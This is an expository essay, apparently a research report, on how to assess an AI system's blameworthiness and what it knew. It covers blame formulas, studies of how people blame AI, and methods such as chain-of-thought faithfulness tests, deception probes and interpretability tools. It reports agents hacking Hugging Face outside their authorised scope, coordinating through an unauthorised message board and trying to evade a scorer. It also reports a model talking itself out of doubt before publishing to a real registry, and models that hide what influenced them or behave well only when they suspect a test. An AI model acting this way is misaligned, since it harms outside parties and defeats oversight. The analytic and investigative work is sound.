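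An obvious objection is that she had no more control over forgetting than over her height. But tracing is also open to objection, since it would excuse most drivers who kill someone through inattention. For the Mythos 5 run, an assessor would look for different evidence under each approach. An assessor who accepts tracing would look for a point at which the model recognised that it ought to stop or check, and went on anyway. The model came close to this early on, when it wrote that attacking a real registry would be wrong, and arguing itself out of that doubt might count as a benighting act. On Sher's approach, the assessor could rely on the bias that Anthropic's researchers found in how the model weighed its evidence, even if the model never noticed that bias.

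### A formula for degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame as a matter of degree. They start from the agent's epistemic state, in which they include its preferences. An agent's blameworthiness for an outcome, compared with an alternative act, is:

blame = max(0, Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

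Here o is the outcome, a is the act, a′ is the alternative and c is the cost of each act to the agent. The first factor is how much more likely the act made the outcome. The second reduces blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more. The assessor chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any of them.

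A measure of blame has to account for cost because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. If Bob's own death is assigned a cost of 100 and N is 101, his blame is 1 × 1/101, or about 0.01.

The formula also assigns blame separately for each outcome. In another example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If he does nothing and pulling the lever would have required no sacrifice from him, his blame is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

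These probabilities need not be the agent's own. A man who has drunk several beers may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone on the way home. A doctor who was too lazy to read the literature on a drug may honestly believe it has no serious side effects, and prescribe it to a patient with a heart condition the literature warned about, who then dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it wrong to use the agent's estimate in either case. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had, given the published warning. Their definition lets the assessor use whichever probabilities she considers appropriate, so she has to decide between Zimmerman and Sher herself before she can apply it.

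### A calculation for the published package

An invented version of the PyPI incident shows how much depends on this choice. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what Mythos 5 represented. Suppose that publishing the package harms an outsider with probability 0.9 if the environment is real, and that stopping never harms anyone. Stopping has a cost of 10 because the model fails the exercise, and N is 100, so the cost factor is (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9.

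| Whose probability | Chance that the environment is real | Increase in the chance of harm | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| A careful agent's, on the same evidence | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.486 |
| With hindsight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The careful agent's estimate gives thirty times as much blame as the model's own. Changing N matters much less: raising it from 100 to 1,000 would lift the middle figure only from 0.486 to about 0.535. The hindsight figure would be an unfair measure of blame, because it depends on information the model may have had no way of getting.

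The timing of the estimate also matters. Suppose the model put the chance at 0.3 when it first had the doubt, and at 0.02 after arguing itself out of it. Based on the first estimate, the blame for publishing would have been 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. An assessor who uses only the final estimate assigns the model less blame because it persuaded itself to dismiss the doubt.

The model is more to blame if it had an easier way to prevent the harm. If it could have asked the organisers whether the registry was real, at a cost of 2, and this would also have prevented any harm, the careful agent's degree of blame becomes 0.54 × 0.98 = 0.529. Incident reports should therefore list what else the system could have done, including small precautions.

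The result would be the same if no one had installed the package, because the formula uses only probabilities from before the act. This fits Zimmerman's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he denies that consequences add to an agent's blame, even if the agent foresaw them.

Some of the inputs can be learned from data instead of guessed. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) built the definition into a system that learns its probabilities, and if needed its utilities, from records of past decisions. They compared its judgments with people's in three areas: lung cancer staging, managing a team and trolley problems. Learning utilities from these records assumes that people tend to choose what they value most, so a system trained on a careless hospital's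 records would learn that hospital's poor standards.

### Blame in versions A and B

Suppose again that the woman would have heeded a warning, and that the model loses nothing by giving either answer. Its blame for her illness then equals the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. If the model puts this probability at 0.99 in version A and 0.01 in version B, its blame by its own estimates is 0.99 in A and 0.01 in B, although the harm was 0.7 in both.

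If a careful agent who saw only the photograph would put the chance of poison at 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 in both versions. That seems about right for version B, where the model was more confident than the photograph justified, but it is far too low for version A. A model that has recognised a poisonous species should not be blamed less because others might have missed it. An assessor could avoid this by using the higher of the careful agent's estimate and the model's own.

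That rule has its own drawback. If the mushroom were plainly shop-bought but the model classified it as a poisonous species, answering "edible" would be true and harmless, yet the model would still be highly blameworthy under the rule because of the risk implied by its classification. Some philosophers accept this result. Ishtiyaque Haji, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties blame to whether a person "takes herself to be doing wrong", even when the act is harmless.

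The degree of blame also leaves out what the agent was trying to achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that, by their definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he meant only to save the five. They treat intention separately and, much as in the test for deception, ask whether the agent would have acted differently if the act had not affected the outcome. A model that calls the mushroom edible because users like good news does not intend the woman's illness, even if it represents the species correctly. Most people would blame it less than a model that wanted her to fall ill, but the 0.99 degree of blame does not reflect that difference.

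### When the outcome was certain anyway

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility for an outcome in a way meant to apply to present-day systems. He regards responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. An agent is responsible if its act meets a causal condition and an epistemic one.

The causal condition builds on an idea from legal theory. An act is a cause if it was enough, together with other things that actually happened, to bring about the outcome, and those other things would not have been enough without it. The influence can pass through several steps. Beckers adds that the agent must have had some alternative that would not have produced the outcome by the same route.

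The epistemic condition is that, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative was better in one of two ways:

- it would have made the outcome less likely;
- it would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent's own act caused it.

Beckers departs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in the second clause. In one example, two assassins fire at the same moment, and both bullets go through the victim's heart. Each assassin was certain that the other would shoot, so for each of them the victim's death had a probability of 1 whether he fired or not. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, neither is to blame, because firing increased the probability of death by 1 − 1 = 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible for the killing. On his definition both are, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making the death more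 likely.

He ranks the two clauses because of another example. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will set off a bomb. By turning on his own switch, he makes the explosion certain. Because of how the bomb is wired, this also lowers, from 60% to 40%, the chance that his choice will cause the explosion. The assassin is still plainly responsible, so an agent cannot escape responsibility by reducing its causal role if it makes the outcome more likely.

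Several AI systems may contribute to the same harm. Suppose the woman shows her mushroom to two chatbots. Both represent it as poisonous, and each is certain that the other will call it edible and that she will then eat it. Both answer "edible". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns neither any blame for her illness, while Beckers's definition makes both responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognize this difficulty and describe fishermen who all overfish, each justifiably expecting the others to do so, and who each get very little blame. They suggest first judging the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame would be close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them, but they leave open how to divide it.

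Beckers first explains the epistemic condition as whether the agent should have been able to foresee the outcome, but his formal definition uses what the agent believed. Under that definition, the lazy doctor who gave his drug no chance of harming anyone would not be responsible for the death. But a model that gave the mushroom a 1% chance of being poisonous would be responsible, because answering "poisonous" would have been safer. Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility, and this model's would be very small, but they too depend on the agent's own probabilities. To hold the doctor responsible, an assessor would have to replace the doctor's probabilities with better ones, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

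### "Should have known" when others did the training

The model in version B misidentifies the mushroom because of how its developer trained it. The model did not choose its training photographs or avoid learning about fungi, so someone who traces blame back through earlier acts will find none by the model and will arrive at the developer. If the developer knew that it ought to test the chatbot on poisonous species and released it untested, then the developer, not the model, was knowingly at fault.

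Rosen's example of Gus works in the same way. Gus takes a drug that destroys his self-control and hits an old woman on the subway. If he took it deliberately, to experience his dark side for a novel, he is responsible for the assault. If somebody drugged him against his will, he may have an excuse. A model's dispositions resemble the second case more than the first, except that the model had no will before training that anyone could override.

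During a run, however, a model can affect what it later represents, for example by leaving a file unopened or deciding that a worrying detail belongs to the scenario. Its tendency to do so also comes from training, which gives it part of the defense available to the father in Rosen's example, set in 1952, who was brought up to his beliefs. Rosen excuses the father because the arguments against his view were hard to find and nobody around him was making them. Mythos 5 had evidence that the registry was real and had already drawn the right conclusion from it, at least tentatively, before explaining it away, so its training is a weaker excuse than the father's upbringing.

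Sher's approach puts less weight on where a disposition came from. Nobody chooses to be forgetful, and we still hold forgetful people to account. But we do so partly because they can learn from a lapse, for instance by tying a note to their car keys. A deployed model does not normally change its own weights after a mistake, and its next instance may have no record of the mistake. If "should have known" implies that the agent could have made itself more careful, the phrase fits a developer better than a model.

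Beckers avoids these questions by assuming that a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it can't distinguish Gus from a sober attacker. If a saboteur poisoned a model's training data, the model would still be running its program correctly, so its actions would count as under its control.

"Should have known" can also express a standard, so an assessor can find that a model should have known something without deciding whether an AI system can be blamed at all. The law of negligence applies similar standards. Rosen's test is what morality requires of "people like you in your circumstances", and it isn't obvious who those people are for an AI system. Anthropic compared its model with a person when it wrote that a human participant would probably have realised that the exercise had left the simulation. A developer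 might prefer to compare it with other models of the same generation, but that would set a low standard if they all made the same mistake. The requirements of the job seem a better guide. A patient with an allergy needs her adviser to read the letter, whether the adviser is a pharmacist or a program.

### How people assign blame to AI systems

Many philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a robot. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online labour market, and 513 remained after attention checks. Each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution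 or did not. In half of the versions a dry season left many people ill, while in the others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and no one suffered. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

What Jarvis knew had the largest effect on how people rated both blame and wrongness. The researchers measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors have been set aside. For blame, it was 0.219 for what Jarvis knew and 0.038 for what kind of agent he was. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant overall effect. For wrongness, it was 0.189 for what he knew, and the kind of agent made no significant difference. In this story, then, people's judgment of the act, as well as of the agent, depended on what the agent knew.

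Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people want to find a human who can be held responsible, and so play down the robot's part. The finding needs replication because the drop was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and missed the usual threshold when it did not (p = 0.078).

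Participants could also have been speaking figuratively when they said the robot knew. To test this, the researchers asked them how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, or was aware that he would pollute the water. If participants had been speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot, but they did not, and the pattern was much the same for all three agents. People may credit robots with real knowledge, as Stuart and Kneer conclude, or participants may have treated the four wordings as near synonyms when they saw them together.

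*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans around it. In five studies, participants from Britain and the United States read about an AI system and a user who both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how far it could have foreseen them.

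In the first study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, a medium to large difference of 0.66 standard deviations. In the second study, some participants read instead that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. They blamed the user more, with ratings of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The AI received almost the same blame when it chose both the goal and the means as when it chose only the means.

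The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Comparing it with the second study shows how people judged the same act when a human did it and when an AI did.

| What the hacker was told | Blame if the hacker is an AI | Blame if the hacker is a human |
|---|---|---|
| To make money | 74 | 94 |
| To hack bank accounts | 47 | 87 |

People blamed the human more than the AI for the same act, and the gap was wider when the hacker was following orders. Carro and Lagnado think participants assumed that a person is freer than an AI to refuse.

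Blame also depended on who else appeared in the story. In the fourth study, adding a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's about the same. In the fifth, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. A company might therefore change how people judge its customers by describing its product as separate modules.

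The foreseeability ratings are a reason not to rely too heavily on such judgments. In the second study, the AI carried out the same hack whether it chose the method or the user did, yet participants rated its ability to foresee the losses at 69 when it chose and 52 when the user chose. They may have decided who was to blame and then adjusted their view of what the AI could foresee. An assessor who believes she is basing blame on what a system knew may likewise be partly basing her view of what it knew on whom she blames.

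Both papers rely on short invented stories and on the judgments people say they would make, and neither sample extends beyond two English-speaking countries. Carro and Lagnado add that an instruction to hack might be part of a security exercise, and that an AI might think it is being tested. Their stories left this possibility out, although it was the main source of dispute about the Claude incidents. Stuart and Kneer's participants also had an easier task than an assessor, because they could read in one sentence of the story whether Jarvis knew.

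## Finding out what the system represented

Stuart and Kneer told their participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. An investigator who wants the same fact about a real system has to establish it from evidence. She needs only a log to read what the system received, but to alter its activations she needs the model's weights, specialist staff and a lot of computing time. It makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to get, because it can make the rest unnecessary.

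### What the system was told and shown

The investigator first collects everything that reached the model, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any files or images, and the results of any commands the model ran. She needs these as the model received them. If a program shortens long records to fit the model's input limit, a letter about a patient's penicillin allergy may be in the hospital's system but never reach the model. An app that shrinks a photograph of a mushroom may remove the detail of the gills.

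The inputs limit what the model could have represented about the case. Without the letter, the model could at most have guessed at the allergy. The inputs and a few test questions about the model's general knowledge may be enough for the investigator to reach an evidence-relative verdict.

But a model can receive a fact and overlook it, as happened with the letter in one version of the antibiotic case. It is therefore easier to show from the inputs that a model didn't know a fact than to show that it did.

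### The chain of thought

Next she reads the model's reasoning, preferably the raw text, since some developers show users only a summary. Suppose the chatbot wrote "the white gills and the ring suggest a death cap" before answering "edible". That would be good evidence that it represented the mushroom as poisonous, especially if later steps relied on that identification.

Reasoning text is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several signs of unfaithful reasoning, including giving the same answer to two contradictory questions with a different argument each time, and reasoning that contradicts the final answer. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are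 generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Another test uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's cases. For one kind of hint, the rate across all the models was only 35.5%. Young followed the design of a 2025 Anthropic test, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

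These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the hint did or did not influence the answer, and that a model never mentions a hint it didn't use. If the model acknowledges 90% of the hints that influence its answers, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that this hint did so from 50% to about 9%. If the model acknowledges only 40%, the probability falls to about 38%.

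The rates are uncertain. In earlier work, Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, agreement between methods was in places hardly better than chance. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

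A keyword search also showed that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hints' influence but suppress it in their answers. A more innocent explanation is that a final answer normally sets out the case for its conclusion and leaves out how the model got there. Either way, an investigator who has only the answers will miss many of these acknowledgements.

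Hint tests measure whether the text includes one particular cause of an answer. Text that omits that cause may still contain useful information about what the model represented. It may also contain sentences that had no effect on the answer. Researchers have tested for such sentences by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether its answer changed. According to Young, the effect of these changes varied substantially between tasks.

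An investigator should give less weight to a statement the model needed in order to continue. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the package registry was simulated, which allowed it to carry on with its plan. Its earlier remark that the registry might be real got in the way of the plan, so that remark is better evidence of what the model represented at that point.

### Reruns with one fact changed

To find out whether a fact affected what the model did, an investigator can go back to a saved point in the transcript, change that fact and let the model continue. She does this many times and compares the results with reruns from the unchanged transcript. If the behaviour differs, it depends on the fact she changed. Anthropic's researchers used this method to learn how much a notice forbidding access affected Claude Opus 4.7.

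A rerun could also help distinguish versions A and B of the mushroom case. The investigator keeps the photograph but has the user say that she is labelling a museum specimen and won't eat it. If the chatbot now answers "poisonous", it can recognise the species, and the original answer looks like a lie. If it still answers "edible", a mistake becomes more likely, although the chatbot might be lying both times.

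Changing only one fact is hard. A museum specimen may be more likely than a forager's find to belong to a notable species, so the model might change its identification because of the word "museum". An edit can also make a transcript look artificial and lead the model to treat the situation as a test. An investigator can reduce these risks by trying several edits that should have the same effect.

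If a new fact doesn't change what a model does, the model may have overlooked the fact, registered it but acted as before, or already assumed it. The last possibility could explain why further evidence that the target was a real company made so little difference to Opus 4.7.

Small samples are also a problem. If the number of "edible" answers drops from 6 of 10 to 3 of 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The investigator also needs access to the same model with the same settings, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time she starts.

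### Probes

To build a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a mushroom is poisonous, a researcher might show the model photographs of 500 poisonous and 500 edible mushrooms and record the activations at one layer. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the activations carry information about whether a mushroom is poisonous.

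Probes can detect quite specific facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes several examples. In one, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. The probes succeeded, although nobody had given the network a picture of the board.

The researchers could check these probes because they knew where the tiles were. The investigator in the mushroom case has a harder problem because she wants to know what the model represented the mushroom as, and in version B the model was mistaken. If she labels her training photographs with the true species, some labels will not match what the model represented. She can reduce this error by training the probe only on species the model reliably identifies, but then she has to assume that the probe also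 works on species the model confuses.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports results for probes for deception by AI agents working under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of falsification higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But someone who uses a probe has to choose a threshold. When the researchers set it so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% rate.

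The runs in this test came from Gemini, but the researchers replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the activations from that model. Their probe therefore detects how GLM processes a record of falsification. It could help an auditor pick out runs worth reading, but it can't establish what Gemini represented when it wrote them.

Even a probe on the right model may detect a kind of behaviour without showing that the model was aware of it. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered people. But as Chalmers points out, one can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, a signal that appears whenever a model writes something false may reflect an unusual style of answer rather than a representation of the answer as false.

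### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers alter the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. In the Othello experiment, they changed the pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile, which is much better evidence that it had been using the pattern to represent the board.

Interventions can also mislead. In a well-known experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found the part of a language model most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome, as one would expect of a changed belief. But when other researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edit had changed how the model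 responded to some phrases without consistently changing where it placed the tower.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a technique that both reads and alters a model's internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the research, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model might produce, then or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, so that the result would reflect what the activations generally dispose the model to say and not what it happened to say in one conversation. The lens is then

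lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, and J is the matrix of averaged effects. The function norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the highest-ranking words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" ranked high while it counted, although neither appeared in the prompt or the answer.

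In safety tests, the lens sometimes picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, hidden malicious tendencies could appear, so some of the model's good behaviour had apparently depended on its taking the situation to be artificial. In the Claude incidents, the same assumption seems to have had the opposite effect, because it made an attack look harmless. An investigator who finds that a model recognised a test still has to find out how that affected its behaviour.

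The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also produces words rather than statements, so if "fake" ranks high while a model attacks a company's website, the model may be representing the company, a password, or the whole exercise as fake. Removing representations can also weaken the model's reasoning, and that alone might explain a change in its behaviour. With everything the lens can read suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. An investigator can check for this effect by removing an unrelated representation of similar strength and comparing the results.

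### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal signal is enough like a belief to be called one. A signal can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the signal mostly matches the truth on questions that the model should be able to answer.
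- **Coherence:** it stays the same when someone rewords a statement, reverses when the statement is negated, and also works for combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it, as one would on a belief, in producing its output.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in a set of test questions. The probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to confirm online. A probe that had found the model's beliefs should also be accurate on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined some probes that were over 80% accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell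 to between 40% and 60%.

Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not treat "even" and "odd" as both likely. But a false picture of the world can also be coherent. The statements that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories fit together about as well as statements about the real London, so a coherent signal might track a fiction.

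Uniformity matters because investigators most need to read a model's beliefs where they don't know the right answers themselves. If the same way of reading beliefs works for cities, arithmetic and medicine, it will probably work for mushrooms. In one study of existing models, the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements, which is some evidence against strong uniformity. Better methods might find a more complicated pattern that covers both, so Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a question of what researchers can read.

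A signal that a probe can read in a model's activations shows what the model acted on only if the model's later calculations use it. An unused signal may be like a letter about a patient's allergy in a hospital filing cabinet that nobody opens. Anyone who searched the cabinet could learn about the allergy, but the letter played no part in the prescription. To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers can ask the model whether a statement is true, reverse the signal and check whether the model's answers get worse.

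The test is more complicated in the mushroom case. Suppose the chatbot in version A says "edible" because users like good news. If a researcher reverses its representation of the mushroom as poisonous, the chatbot will still answer "edible", and she might wrongly conclude that it never used the representation. She should also check outputs that the representation would affect if the chatbot answered honestly, such as the symptoms it tells a doctor to expect or its answer about the museum specimen. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise the general problem that nobody can predict how a belief will affect an output without knowing something about the system's aims, because true beliefs help a deceptive system as well as an honest one.

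The standards allow for false beliefs, even though accuracy is the first of them. An investigator can use familiar species to establish that a signal tracks what the model takes a mushroom to be, then check that signal on the photograph in version B. If the signal indicates an edible species, and the model's recipe and storage advice depend on it, the model has a false belief about the mushroom. She couldn't draw that conclusion if she had tested the signal only on this photograph.

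Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets their standards for belief. If so, they think it would not be very useful to speak of a model's beliefs. An investigator could still report narrower facts, for instance that a pattern carried information about the species and affected the answer.

### Beliefs, goals and a complete record

The chatbot's belief that the mushroom was poisonous does not by itself explain its answer, because it might have wanted to please the user, to harm her or to finish quickly. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as that the mushroom is poisonous. A system may believe a proposition, consider it 30% likely, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument.

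Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to establish what a system represented. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the complete proposition doesn't establish the system's attitude towards it. A system that represents members of some group as often refused loans may have learned a fact about banks, or it may have adopted refusing them loans as a goal.

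Chalmers proposes a long-term aim he calls thought logging, which means recording a system's most important attitudes as they change. In his example, the log for a chess program lists the program's goal of winning, then its judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then its goal of making that move. A similar log for version A might list a judgment, with a probability of 0.99, that the mushroom is poisonous, and then a goal of pleasing the user, while the log for version B would have a different first entry.

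No current method can produce such a log. Most probes have to be trained separately for each proposition, so they can't reveal a thought nobody expected. Most are also built to detect beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Reasoning text is closest in form, because it is already in sentences and often mentions goals and probabilities, but it can be unfaithful and is probably very incomplete.

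Chalmers explains that a neural network's attitudes at a given moment would be in its activations if they are active and in its weights if they are stored. If stored knowledge is enough for blame, as it may be for the babysitter who forgot the allergy, an investigator can look for it by asking the model other questions. If only active awareness counts, the investigator has to study the activations from the moment of the act.

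According to a widely held view in philosophy, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so some facts about a thought may lie outside the system. A model connected to the real PyPI and one connected to a perfect copy could have exactly the same activations, so no probe could show which registry either was using. The investigator can still check for content that both models would share, such as whether they represented the registry at that address as serving the public.

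### How much a probe's signal proves

In the mushroom case, a chatbot called a poisonous mushroom edible. Suppose an investigator has a probe for whether the chatbot represented the mushroom as poisonous. Before using the probe, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot did. She knows that the probe fires in 80% of the cases in which the model represents a mushroom as poisonous, and in 5% of the others.

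In 1,000 such answers, the model represented the mushroom as poisonous in about 100, and the probe fires in 80 of those. It also fires in 45 of the other 900. So 80 of the 125 signals are correct, and the probability that the model represented this mushroom as poisonous is 80/125, or 64%. Many people would expect a figure closer to 95%, because the probe fires in only 5% of the answers in which the model didn't represent the mushroom as poisonous. They overlook that there are about nine times as many of those answers as ones in which it did.

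The result depends heavily on the probability she started with.

| Probability before using the probe | If the probe fires | If it does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

In most civil cases, English and American courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A probability of 64% would meet that standard if the court accepted the inputs. It would probably not meet the American standard for some civil claims, "clear and convincing evidence", which lawyers often put at around 75%. It falls well short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which people commonly put at 90% or more. Courts generally avoid fixing such numbers, and many are reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone.

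A second piece of evidence can help a lot. Suppose the chatbot also described the symptoms of poisoning correctly to a doctor, and that this is ten times as likely if it had represented the mushroom as poisonous as if it had not. The odds rise from 80:45 to 800:45, a probability of about 95%. This calculation assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, given what the model represented. A second probe trained on the same photographs would add much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first.

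Published error rates can also measure something other than what an auditor is judging. The 2% false-alarm rate in *AgentDecept* is for single neutral turns. If an auditor flagged a run whenever any turn set off the probe, and the errors were independent, an innocent run of 30 turns would have a 45% chance of being flagged. The probe catches 56.8% of guilty runs, so a flag would raise the probability that a run is guilty from 10% to only about 12%.

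### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the following month, describes what the agents knew and wanted. The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

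The agents' instructions were the first piece of evidence. Each agent had an exercise from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in which it had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that it should use no other method. The agents had therefore been told the limits of the task, unlike Claude in Anthropic's exercises, whose prompts set no limits on where to look. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

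The investigators then obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. They ran automatic classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and examined the flagged passages to find out whether agents recognised that their activity was out of scope. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

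Some agents also acted on this recognition. One described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. These cases nearly meet the standard of use, because the agents' view of what was acceptable changed what they did. Such restraint was rare, but an agent that gives a reason for overriding a limit has at least taken the limit into account.

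The agents' behaviour was also good evidence of a false belief. After reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answer in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not included this check. The agents spent days trying to get round it, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others do so. That effort is hard to explain unless they believed the check was real. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein argued that investigators had to look inside language models partly because the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal beliefs. Agents that pursue a plan for days give investigators much more behaviour to study.

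The evidence about motives is weaker. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It assigned several motives to many of them. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

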